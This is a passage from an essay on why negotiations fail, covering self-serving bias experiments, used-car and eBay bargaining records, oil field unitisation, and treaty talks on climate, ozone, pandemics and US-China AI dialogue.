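People can also disagree about what is fair when they have the same information. In a 1979 study, David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people to imagine that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. Those who imagined being the ten-hour worker thought fair pay for the ten hours was $35.24 on average, while those who imagined being the seven-hour worker thought it was $30.29. Psychologists use the term self-serving bias for this tendency to favour one's own side when judging what is fair or likely.

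In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested whether such a bias causes bargaining failures. They used material from a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had the same pages. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they had thirty minutes to settle. If they failed, an award of $30,560 would apply. A judge had set this award after reading the file, but the players didn't know the figure.

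The defendant received $10 to bargain with, and each dollar stood for $10,000 in the lawsuit. Every five minutes, both players submitted a figure. If the figures overlapped, they settled at the midpoint. Otherwise, each paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. A pair that failed to settle in any of the six rounds paid $25,000 each, or $5 in real money between them.

Before bargaining, each player guessed the judge's award and wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. Players earned a dollar if their guess was within $5,000 of the award. Half of the pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and the rest only after reading it and writing down both answers.

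When people knew from the start whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles later. The plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by about $18,500 on average in the first group and about $7,000 in the second.

Private information about the case can't explain this difference, because neither player had any. Both groups read the same pages, faced the same fees and had the same reasons to bluff. Earlier studies had found that pairs with more biased guesses settled less often, but this might have been because aggressive people make bolder guesses and also bargain harder. The 1995 experiment rules out that explanation. Chance decided who learned their role early, so the two groups should have contained similar numbers of stubborn people. Those who learned their role early seem to have read the file as advocates.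 Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, notes that the timing of the roles no longer seems to matter after accounting for differences in the players' perceptions.

Learning a role early affected both whether people thought their demand was fair and whether they expected the judge to support it, so the experiment does not show which belief led them to hold out.

The players' disagreement about the judge didn't make a deal impossible at the start. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of $50,000 and the defendant expects $30,000. If they never settle, each will pay $25,000 in fees. In the first round, the plaintiff should therefore accept anything above $25,000, and the defendant should pay anything below $55,000. This leaves a range of $30,000. Each failed round then uses up $10,000 in fees that they could have saved. In round n, the amount they can still save is

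$10,000 × (6 − n)

By the fourth round, settling would save the pair only $20,000 in total. That equals the gap between their forecasts, so no settlement looks better to both of them than waiting for the judge. A moderate bias leaves many early settlements that both would accept, but it prevents a deal if they spend the first few rounds fighting over shares.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment on computers. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, and the way they weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis (which compares how well hypotheses predict the data) favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider their replication a success. Their result supports the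 direction of the original finding, but suggests that the drop from 28% to 6% is too large to expect elsewhere.

### Making people doubt their own case

If biased reading causes negotiations to fail, reducing the bias should prevent some of the failures. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested this with 49 pairs of business students, who negotiated the same lawsuit for points towards their course grades. All the students knew their roles before reading the case. About half then had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

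| | No list | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between forecasts | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

An immediate settlement would have saved each pair $50,000 in fees. Pairs without the list lost 55% of this amount, and those with it lost 27%. Most of the 27% loss came from pairs who settled only after several rounds, so counting only failed talks would miss much of the cost.

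The two failure rates represent only nine pairs and one pair. The instructions also told students that disputants often overlook their own weaknesses and are then surprised by the judge, so some students may have guessed what the experimenters wanted and become more accommodating. In earlier experiments by the same team, simply telling people about the bias had no effect. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

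In one later experiment, law students who listed the weaknesses in their own case made less biased predictions of the judge's decision, but their views of a fair settlement stayed biased. A negotiator may therefore accept that a court would probably rule against her and still feel that she deserves more. In another experiment, law students acting as advocates became biased within forty minutes of starting a case, and a simple intervention failed to correct the bias.

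Professional negotiators' greater experience may not make them much less biased than students. As Babcock and colleagues point out, a lawyer who keeps getting worse awards than she expected can blame the judges instead of her own forecasts. The complexity of real disputes could also make the bias worse. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, studied simulated disputes in which failing to settle led to a strike that cost both sides money. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of fairness were more biased. Background information about the dispute increased the bias, and so did giving the two sides different strike costs. Treaty negotiators have far more background to interpret, and delay often harms some of them much more than others. But they also have months to test their arguments on each other, and Thompson and Loewenstein found that bargaining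 reduced the bias.

### Unequal groups facing a shared loss

Countries that negotiate over climate change have to divide a cost, and some of them became rich through the activities that caused the problem. Alessandro Tavoni, Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues modelled this situation in 2011 with 240 students in Germany. Groups of six played ten rounds, and each person began with €40 and could pay up to €4 per round into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, there was a 50% chance that everyone would lose their remaining money.

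The experimenters fixed the payments for the first three rounds. In some groups, everyone paid €2 per round. In others, three people paid €4 per round and three paid nothing, which left three poor members with €28 each and three rich ones with €40 each. Both kinds of group then had €36 in the fund and needed another €84.

Inequality creates a dispute over shares because the two most obvious rules for splitting the remaining payments give the whole surplus to opposite sides. If nobody pays any more, a poor member keeps €14 on average and a rich one €20. To reach the target, each pair of one rich and one poor member has to pay another €28. If everyone pays the same from now on, each pays €14, and the poor member ends up with €14, no better than without a deal. If everyone ends up with the same amount, the poor member pays €8 and the rich one €20. Both then keep €20, so the rich member gains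 nothing.

Half of the equal groups reached the target, compared with a fifth of the unequal ones. In other groups, members could make non-binding pledges about how much they planned to pay, and 70% of the equal groups and 60% of the unequal groups succeeded. Each of the four versions had only ten groups, so chance could easily account for some of these differences.

Disputes over shares can't explain all of the failures, since even equal groups often missed the target. The students couldn't force each other to pay, so some may have been free-riding, and others may have held back because they expected the group to fail. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich members tended to make up for the first three rounds by paying more later, especially if they signalled early that they were willing to. They were spending money that the experimenters had given them that day, whereas a government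 would have to persuade its taxpayers to pay more.

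## Records of real bargaining: cars, online sales and oil fields

Some records of professional bargaining are large enough to estimate how often worthwhile deals fail. Unlike an experimenter, however, someone reading market records usually can't tell whether a worthwhile deal was possible. When a buyer and seller fail to agree on a car, the buyer may have valued it less than the seller did, in which case they lost nothing. Or there may have been a price that suited both. The records can't distinguish these cases because they show what each side offered, but not the most the buyer would have paid or the least the seller would have accepted.

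To measure lost deals, a researcher has to infer what each side would have accepted. Larsen (2019) points out in *The losses from failed negotiations* that nearly every empirical study of bargaining avoids this problem by assuming that bargaining is efficient.

### Used cars

Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six American auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were used-car dealers, and the sellers were either other dealers or large institutions such as banks and rental companies. Each seller set a secret reserve price before the bidding began. If the bidding stopped below that price, the highest bidder could bargain with the seller by phone through the auction house, with the last bid as the first offer. The seller could accept, make a higher counteroffer or end the talks, and the buyer could respond to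 a counteroffer in the same three ways. Calls typically came two or three hours apart.

The auction makes it possible to estimate what buyers would have paid. A dealer does best to keep bidding until the price reaches what the car is worth to him, and then drop out. Bidding therefore stops at roughly the most that the dealer with the second-highest valuation would have paid. From many thousands of these prices, Larsen could estimate the distribution of the highest valuations.

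Sellers reveal something about how much they value their cars when they respond to the last bid. A seller who accepts $6,000 must value the car at less than that, and one who ends the talks must value it at more. A seller who makes a counteroffer could value it at more or less than $6,000. Suppose 50% of sellers accept a bid of $6,000, 30% end the talks and 20% make a counteroffer. Then between 50% and 70% of sellers value the car at less than $6,000. Repeating this calculation at every price gives upper and lower limits on the distribution of sellers' values, which is why Larsen reports his results as ranges.

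About 35% of the negotiations failed. Larsen estimates that in 17–24% of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did but they still made no deal. A deal would therefore have benefited both sides in roughly half or more of the failed negotiations. These missed deals lost 17–23% of the possible surplus on cars sold by dealers and 12–20% on cars sold by institutions. The loss per car ranged from several hundred dollars to more than a thousand, for cars that typically sold for $6,000 to $10,000.

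Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that private information makes some loss unavoidable. Larsen calculated that even the best possible procedure would have lost $9 to $59 a car. When the sellers were dealers, actual bargaining lost $377 to $1,123 a car more than this procedure would have. The best procedure would still have missed some worthwhile trades, but mostly ones with little to gain. The unavoidable loss was probably small because each buyer had just outbid everyone else, so the possible gain was usually large compared with each side's uncertainty about what the car was worth to the other. McAfee's results for fixed prices are consistent with this explanation.

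Hidden information may still cause most of the loss. Larsen suggests that the traders may be in one of the worse of many possible equilibria, or that taking turns to make offers may be a poor procedure. The ideal procedure may also be out of reach, since it assumes that everyone knows how values are spread and can follow complicated rules. In each case, the traders could be losing deals because they bluff about their limits, though hidden information alone doesn't force them to lose this much.

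Few of the talks lasted long. Dealers selling cars made a counteroffer in about 19,600 cases, and the buyer walked away in roughly two thirds of them. One pair kept going for ten rounds and agreed on a price $2,600 above the last bid.

The person relaying the offers also seems to affect whether traders reach a deal. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, compared the auction company's employees who handled such calls and found that the best were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst. The best did this by helping traders agree sooner, not by pressing those who disagreed to carry on. Unless the weaker employees happened to get harder cases, better mediation could have prevented some of the failures without any change in what the traders knew.

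After a failed negotiation, the seller can offer the car again and the dealer can bid on a similar one. Larsen's estimates account for this, because a dealer with good prospects elsewhere will bid less today. But they treat those prospects as fixed, so they don't measure how much traders would gain if bargaining at the auctions improved permanently.

### Offers on eBay

Many eBay sellers let buyers propose a price below the listed one. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2018), Backus, Blake and colleagues studied these exchanges on more than 25 million listings. They found that a third ended in immediate agreement and that most of the others ended in a late agreement or none. NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (2020) gives a lower figure for immediate agreement, about 17%. On either figure, most exchanges did not end in the immediate agreement that Rubinstein predicted.

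Buyers and sellers also tended to propose and accept the midpoint between their two latest offers, a habit that existing theory did not explain. In the version published in 2020, Backus and his co-authors conclude that norms of behaviour are important to whether bargaining succeeds. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues found the same habit in seven settings, including rickshaw rides, insurance claims and negotiations over international tariffs (*Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, 2021).

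The midpoint between two offers works as a focal point. If a seller asks $100 and a buyer offers $60, $80 is the obvious compromise. But the seller could have moved the compromise to $90 by asking $120. So a norm of splitting the difference may help people reach agreement, but it may also encourage them to start further apart.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Stubborn Bargaining*, Send and Serena (2021) call an eBay seller stubborn if she demands the same price more than once. They found that sellers who had done so before were more likely to do so again. This gives some support to Abreu and Gul's assumption that buyers have reason to take obstinacy seriously, but it doesn't show whether these sellers are stubborn by nature or have learned that stubbornness works.

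In the most recent estimate for eBay, from *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025), talks over the median product fail 37% of the time even when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The comparable rate in Larsen's data on used cars is roughly 21–27%, counting only talks where both sides could have gained. The higher rate on eBay need not mean a larger loss, because someone who fails to buy a used camera can often find another one the same day.

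Owners can sometimes avoid haggling by holding an auction. Early twentieth-century decisions by the Texas legislature left neighbouring parcels of land under different rules for leasing oil and gas rights. *Relinquishing Riches* (Covert and Sweeney, 2023) found that during the fracking boom, auctioned leases brought at least 55% larger up-front payments than negotiated ones and produced 40% more output. The larger payments partly moved money from drillers to landowners, but the extra output increased the total gains. Some of that output may have come from finding better drillers rather than from avoiding disputes over shares. An auction also needs competing bidders, and firms that already drill into the same reservoir have only each other to bargain with.

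### Sharing an oil field

In the United States, oil under private land belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, and it flows underground towards wells that lower the pressure. A firm that leaves its oil in the ground may lose it to a neighbour, so each firm drills too many wells and pumps too fast. Many reservoirs contain dissolved gas, which helps the oil flow. When the pressure falls too quickly, the gas escapes first and much of the oil stays permanently trapped.

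Firms can stop this race through unitisation, in which one firm operates the whole field and all of them share the revenue and costs. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, collected estimates of the gains. A trade journal reported in the 1940s that early unitisation of fields with dissolved gas would recover two to five times as much oil as an unrestrained race. Another estimated in 1957 that firms recovered 44% of the oil in fully unitised fields and 39% in partly unitised ones. For a fairly small reservoir of 100 million barrels, that difference was worth more than $15 million at the time.

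A partial agreement could also be expensive to operate. The firms on the Slaughter field in west Texas failed to agree to run it as a single unit and ended up with 28 separate areas. They spent about $156 million on 427 wells along the boundaries to keep oil from flowing between the areas, though none of these wells was needed to produce oil.

Courts could enforce a unit agreement, and a single operator controlled the wells, so the firms had much less reason to fear cheating than two nuclear rivals would. But they had to agree on permanent shares. Once an operator has closed some wells and pumped water or gas down others, nobody can tell which firm's land a barrel would otherwise have come from, so a firm that accepts too small a share can't expect a correction later.

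In *Oil field unitization*, Wiggins and Libecap (1985) blamed most failures to agree on unequal information about the value of each lease, which gives a firm the right to drill on a piece of land. Each firm knew most about its own wells, and its engineers had to guess what lay between them. On the Prentice field, also in west Texas, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60–100%, which helped delay an agreement for nine years. Side payments didn't solve the problem, because every firm could gain by claiming its lease was better than it looked.

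Small firms had more reason to hold out than large ones. Suppose a field is worth $100 million if the firms unitise now and $95 million if they wait a year. A small firm is offered a 4% share now and expects new drilling results to raise it to 5%. Waiting would bring it $4.75 million instead of $4 million. A large firm that hoped to go from 40% to 41% would get just under $39 million by waiting, compared with $40 million now, because it would bear much more of the $5 million loss. Voluntary agreements therefore tended to come late in a field's life, when the firms had less oil left to save and were less uncertain about who owned it.

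Regulators in Oklahoma and Texas gave small firms a further reason to resist by allowing more wells per acre on small leases, which let the owners drain oil from their neighbours. One acre in Kilgore, Texas, had 27 producing wells. These rules raised what small firms could earn without a deal, and the firms insisted on keeping that advantage in any unit they joined.

### How the law changed the result

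Libecap and Wiggins compared three states with different rules. Wyoming is largely federal land, where the national government sets the terms. The table gives the percentage of each state's oil that came from fully unitised fields.

| | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 58 | 9 | 0 |
| 1960 | 64 | 24 | 7 |
| 1975 | 82 | 38 | 20 |

Texas required every firm's consent to form a full unit. Oklahoma passed a law in 1945 that let a state commission force the remaining firms into a unit once firms with 85% of the acreage had agreed, and lowered the threshold to 63% in 1951. Of 261 randomly sampled Oklahoma fields, 134 had less than unanimous approval. Under the Texas rule, a single dissenter could have prevented a full unit on any of these 134 fields, although some dissenters might have signed if the others had needed their consent.

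On federal land, firms usually formed a unit before anyone had found oil. They shared costs and revenue by acreage, which was easy to accept when nobody knew whose land was richest. Land earned a share only after drilling proved it held enough oil, so the owner of a rich lease didn't have to support many dry ones. Firms that joined also got longer leases from the government and were exempt from a limit on how much land they could hold.

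Older federal fields provide the best evidence that timing mattered. Where firms had developed a field before they negotiated, talks were long and often failed, as they did in Texas and Oklahoma. Drillers discovered Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, in 1917, but firms did not unitise it until 1939.

After allowing for the size and age of the fields, Libecap and Wiggins estimate that federal policy raised the unitised share by an average of about 58 percentage points between 1948 and 1975, compared with the Texas rules. They estimate that Oklahoma's law raised it by 37 points on average, but by only 14 in 1975. With just three states, it is hard to separate the effects of the laws from other differences between the states. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization*, for instance, examines land ownership patterns in Texas and Oklahoma because the relative influence of large and small producers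 doesn't fully explain why the two states' laws differed.

The Texas figures also leave out partial agreements. In 1971, the fifteen largest partial units produced 26% of the state's oil. Weaver (1986) describes how Texas reached substantial unitisation even though, by 1985, it was the only producing state without a law requiring owners to cooperate. So Texan firms captured part of the surplus, and spent some of it on arrangements like the boundary wells at Slaughter.

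The firms that held out in private talks also fought the laws that would have overruled them. In Texas, an association of small producers helped defeat a 1947 bill that would only have allowed voluntary units. After a voluntary law passed in 1949, attempts to make units compulsory failed for another 26 years. In Oklahoma, opponents tried in 1947 to repeal the 1945 law. By 1951, one of the first fields the state forced into a unit was producing an extra 70,000 barrels a day, and most of the opposition had faded.

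### What carries over to a global commons

The oil fields are the closest measured parallel to a global commons such as a fishery or the atmosphere. Each user harms the others by taking more, nobody can switch to different partners, and the race to extract more continues if they fail to agree. The oil fields also come close to the case that interested Bostrom, since courts solved most of the enforcement problem and the firms still failed to agree. CGO's *Contracting and the Commons* applies Libecap's findings to environmental problems more widely, and lists the main influences on success as the group's characteristics, information problems and the distribution of resources.

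But some of the holdouts were probably free-riding. A firm that stays outside a partial unit can benefit from the pressure its neighbours maintain, so it might have refused even a generous share. Geology can also be an obstacle. Smith and Libecap's *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* (2001) examines fields that contain both oil and gas, where voluntary unitisation may not remedy the waste. The low figures for Texas therefore overstate how many deals were lost through disputes over shares alone.

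A handful of powerful states would each bear a large part of the damage from delay, like the large oil firms that wanted to settle early. But this encourages early settlement only if the disputed share is small. In the earlier example, a firm that expected to raise its share from 40% to 50% by waiting would gain from the delay, since half of $95 million is $47.5 million. The balance of power may also matter. Loertscher and Marx (2024) prove in *Bargaining among partners* that when two parties can't be sure which of them values an asset more, they can reach full efficiency only if their bargaining power is equal. If it is certain that one party values the asset far more, bargaining power affects only how they divide the gain.

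Countries would also lack the institutions that ended the deadlock over many oil fields. Oklahoma could overrule firms that held out because they were subject to state law, but no comparable authority can force a nuclear power into a treaty. Countries could still copy the federal approach by agreeing on shares before anyone knows who will gain most, for example by dividing the income from an unexplored seabed equally. But if one country later found that most of the oil lay on its side, no court could make it keep sharing.

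## International negotiations that stalled or succeeded

A treaty may stall for several reasons at once, and four questions help to distinguish them. Was there a deal that every party would have preferred to no deal? Which shares did the parties dispute? Would free-riding, domestic politics or fear of cheating explain the outcome equally well or better? And what losses did the delay cause?

Case studies of negotiations give less certain answers than laboratory experiments. Scholars tend to pick negotiations that failed badly or succeeded famously, and a handful of such cases can't show how often disputes over dividing the gains block treaties. Nobody can observe negotiators' motives, either. A minister who calls a treaty unfair may believe it, but she may also want better terms or a respectable reason not to sign.

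### Climate: from negotiated targets to pledges

A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions bears the cost alone, while the rest of the world gets most of the benefit. Large cuts would almost certainly benefit the world as a whole, so some combination of cuts and payments should leave every country better off than no agreement. Without payments, a country that depends on oil exports could lose more from the cuts than it would gain from a cooler climate.

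How much each country must cut depends heavily on the rule for sharing the cuts. Suppose country A has 300 million people who each emit 16 tonnes a year, and country B has 1.2 billion people who each emit 8. They want to cut their joint emissions by a quarter, or 3.6 billion tonnes. If both cut by the same percentage, A cuts 1.2 billion tonnes and B cuts 2.4 billion. If every person may emit the same amount, A cuts 2.64 billion and B only 0.96 billion. A will tend to favour equal percentages and B equal emissions per person. If they also count past emissions, as poorer countries usually ask, A's share of the cuts grows further.

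The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for 37 countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 emissions, and none for developing countries. American negotiators accepted a cut of 7%, more than they had wanted, as Harstad (2018) recounts in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*. But the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set targets for rich countries alone or would seriously harm the American economy, and no president ever asked it to approve the protocol.

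That vote fits more than one explanation. The senators' objection about developing countries was about how to share the burden, and a treaty with targets for China and India might have met it. But their worry about the economy might have led them to reject any treaty that required real cuts. Free-riding could also explain the vote, since Americans would benefit from other countries' cuts whether or not the United States joined. Fear of undetected cheating explains much less, because a country can't easily hide how much coal and oil it burns. Punishing a breach was harder than detecting one. Canada ratified the protocol, let its emissions rise far above its target, and withdrew in 2011 without penalty.

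By the Copenhagen conference of 2009, China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter, and the old division between countries with and without targets looked increasingly odd. Many governments arrived with pledges they had written at home. A small group led by Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela objected to the resulting accord. The conference decides by consensus, so the group stopped it from adopting the text, although none of the three countries was among the largest emitters. Harstad writes that this in effect delayed the negotiations for years.

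The same approach succeeded in Paris in 2015, and nearly every country signed. Each government chose its own target and the year it would be measured against. The European Union promised to cut emissions 40% below 1990 levels and Switzerland 50%, while the United States promised 26–28% below 2005 levels. Russia promised 25–30% below 1990 levels, but Soviet industry collapsed just after 1990, so most of that cut had already happened.

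### Harstad's model of pledge-and-review

In Harstad's model of the Paris procedure, all countries announce their contributions at the same time, and each proposes only its own. If any country then rejects the full set of pledges, they all wait and start again.

If every government knew exactly how much the others disliked delay, the pledges would fall to zero. Suppose everyone expects each country to pledge a 20% cut. One country could pledge 19% instead, and the others would still sign, because they would prefer a slightly worse deal today to the expected deal after another round of talks. The same reasoning applies to any pledge above zero, so in the only equilibrium, each country does what it would have done without an agreement.

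Uncertainty about patience prevents this collapse. A government may be desperate to sign or may have more pressing problems at home, and nobody knows which until the pledges are on the table. A country that trims its pledge therefore runs a small risk that some other government is in no hurry and refuses. In the simplest version, where every country gives the same weight to every other, Harstad's result is that country i chooses the pledge that maximises

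U_i × U_j^w × U_k^w × …

Here each U is a country's gain over having no agreement, and w is the weight on other countries' gains in country i's pledge. In Nash's solution, w is 1. In Harstad's model, w is below one half if the uncertainty about patience is symmetric and extreme values are less likely than moderate ones, and it falls towards zero as the uncertainty shrinks. Each country therefore gives the others' gains less than half the weight of its own, so they all pledge too little and would all be better off if each cut a little more.

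The size of the loss depends on who takes part. Suppose there are five identical countries, and a cut of x percentage points costs a country x²/20 billion dollars and is worth x billion dollars to each of the others. If all five reached Nash's bargaining solution, each would cut by 40% and gain $80 billion. With pledges and a weight of one half, which is the upper limit for the weight, each would cut by 20% and gain $60 billion.

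But only three of the five countries would join the more demanding treaty. Those three would each cut by 20%, and a country outside the treaty would gain $60 billion at no cost to itself. If a fourth country joined, every member would have to cut by 30% and the newcomer would gain only $45 billion, so it would stay out. Joining a pledge agreement costs less, and no country would be better off outside it.

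| | Negotiated targets | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that join | 3 | 5 |
| Cut by each member | 20% | 20% |
| Gain to each member | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| Gain to each outsider | $60 billion | none outside |
| Total gain | $180 billion | $300 billion |

Harstad finds this pattern in a richer model where countries also invest in clean technology. Wider participation raises total cuts, investment and welfare enough to outweigh the weak pledges. The advantage of pledges can disappear when there are few potential members, or when enough countries would take part anyway. In the example, if all five were sure to join, negotiated targets would yield $400 billion instead of $300 billion. Harstad suggests that governments preferred Kyoto's procedure in the 1990s because most developing countries could contribute little. He suggests they preferred pledges in the 2010s because some of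 those countries had become important emitters. Countries are also more likely to keep modest pledges, since they would gain less by breaking them.

He designed the model with this history in mind, so its fit with Kyoto and Paris is not an independent test. The model does show a drawback of avoiding the dispute over who should cut how much. Governments in Paris let each country decide for itself, and they got weaker cuts than the same countries could have agreed on together. But in the example, free-riding rather than stubbornness keeps the deeper treaty small, so only part of the gap between 20% and 40% is a bargaining cost.

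Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 40% between the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Much of the increase came from China's industrial growth and would have happened under any treaty governments could plausibly have signed, so the increase doesn't measure the harm done by the dispute over shares.

### The climate finance goal of 2024

Pledges to cut emissions don't settle who will pay. In Baku in November 2024, governments had to replace an older promise that rich countries would provide $100 billion a year in climate finance to poorer ones. Developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year. Rich countries offered $250 billion late in the talks and then agreed to at least $300 billion a year by 2035. The deal kept $1.3 trillion as a goal for money from all sources, including private investors. Rich governments also wanted China and the Gulf states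 to contribute, but had to accept a text that only encourages them to do so.

This was an open dispute over shares, but it ended in an agreement little more than a day after the scheduled close. India's delegate denounced the result minutes after the conference adopted it. The developing countries could have refused, but they would have left with no new promise. The promise they got may be worth less than it looks, because nothing forces rich countries to pay. Rich countries reached the earlier $100 billion target two years after their 2020 deadline.

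### The ozone layer: buying consent

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, an earlier environmental treaty, shows how money can persuade reluctant countries to join. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The most important were CFCs, which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans.

Rich countries had good reason to sign the Montreal Protocol. American officials estimated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more to the United States than the cost of replacing CFCs. India and China had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer. They were only beginning to supply hundreds of millions of people with refrigerators, and the substitutes for CFCs were more expensive. If the two countries had stayed outside the protocol and kept expanding CFC production, they could have undone much of what the others achieved. The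 protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but neither India nor China joined on those terms.

In London in 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into it, and developing countries draw on it for the "agreed incremental costs" of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. If a factory could make its refrigerators with CFCs for $10 million or with a substitute for $12 million, the Fund pays the extra $2 million. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

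Under the rule on incremental costs, governments had to agree only on what the switch would cost. This let them avoid the hardest question, which was what share of the gains from a healthy ozone layer each country deserved. A factory owner can still exaggerate the cost of switching, but an engineer can check details such as the price of a compressor. There is no similar way to check how much a government values the climate. Rich and developing countries also have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the spending, so neither group can set the terms alone.

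The timing suggests the payments mattered, but they weren't the only factor. Members of the protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out was becoming costly. Chemical firms such as DuPont were developing substitutes and stood to profit from a ban. The case supports using side payments as part of a package, but it doesn't show what they would have achieved alone.

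The payments were also small. The Baku goal is more than a thousand times the Fund's first annual budget, even after inflation, although much of that money will be loans and private investment. A side payment that large gives countries something else to fight over. The United States at first opposed even the new fund, partly because officials feared it would set a precedent for climate change, and the final text describes the arrangement as "without prejudice" to later ones on other environmental problems.

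### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

In the pandemic talks, the two sides want to trade in kind. When a dangerous new virus appears, laboratories everywhere need samples and genetic sequences quickly to design tests and vaccines, but the country where it appears may have no company that can make either. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought up most of the early vaccine doses, and South Africa faced travel bans within days of reporting the Omicron variant in 2021. A country with that experience has reason to ask what it will get for sharing promptly next time.

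Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the terms of pathogen access and benefit-sharing to an annex. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). They missed their May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but without a finished annex, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Negotiators plan three more rounds between January and March 2027 and aim to finish before the World Health Assembly meets that May.

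There is very probably a deal that everyone would prefer to no deal. Rich countries want early access to pathogens, poorer ones want vaccines, and an outbreak that spread because either was missing would hurt both. The governments had even agreed on the main percentages in 2025. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make about 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produced them, and would donate at least half of that.

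They still have to decide who owes this and when. Developed countries favour anonymous access to genetic sequences, which would prevent benefit-sharing from working effectively, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. If a company anonymously downloads a sequence and designs a vaccine from it, WHO can't know whom to ask for the 20%. Requiring users to register would solve this, but scientists who value open databases may fear it would slow research in the first days of an outbreak.

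In July 2026, the Africa Group and the European Union each presented a complete system. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, finds that the two have much in common, including a laboratory network coordinated by WHO and legally binding contracts. They differ over where samples and data should be kept, the terms on which others may use them, and when a user's obligations begin. Under the African proposal, states or regions would keep control of their pathogens. A manufacturer would need one agreement with a country or regional hub for access and another with WHO for sharing benefits (UA.News, *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*).

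Some of these are less obvious disputes over shares. A company will owe fewer vaccines if its obligation starts when it signs a contract than if it starts when it uses a sequence. But the dispute over contracts also concerns enforcement, so an arbitrator could not end it just by naming a percentage. Poorer countries would hand over a virus immediately and receive vaccines months later, when every government that hosts a factory will be under pressure to keep the doses at home. Buder reports that more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. One side wants these in the annex, while the other wants the annex to set minimum requirements and let WHO negotiate with each manufacturer afterwards.

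Free-riding is a further obstacle. The United States, where many of the largest drug companies are based, announced in January 2025 that it was leaving WHO. American firms can use any sequences that members publish openly without owing anything, but if members restrict access, they slow down firms whose vaccines they may need.

Few of the parties seem to be in a hurry. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, writes that in September several delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. He reports for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the talks from developing countries' perspective, so his account may reflect their views more than those of rich countries. Still, the attitude fits Fearon's prediction that parties bargain longer over terms they expect to last for decades. Rich countries also have little need to hurry,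 because scientists already share many sequences without any annex.

Delay does harm here only if a pandemic arrives before the system exists. If the chance of a pandemic is, say, 2% a year, the chance of one arriving between May 2025 and May 2027 is about 4%. WHO estimated that COVID-19 led to nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. If the annex would have prevented just 1% of the deaths in a similar pandemic, the two-year delay would lead to an average of 6,000 more deaths. Ratification will add to the wait. No single delegation is held responsible for this expected loss, and probably nobody will ever notice it.

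### Talks on the pace of AI

Prominent people in technology and politics called for tighter control of AI in 2026, and some wanted developers to slow down. The White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. The main international result was a dialogue between the United States and China, which the two governments announced in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which commit the governments to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither quoted passage limits what anyone may build.

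President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody gave details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. No written statement from the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

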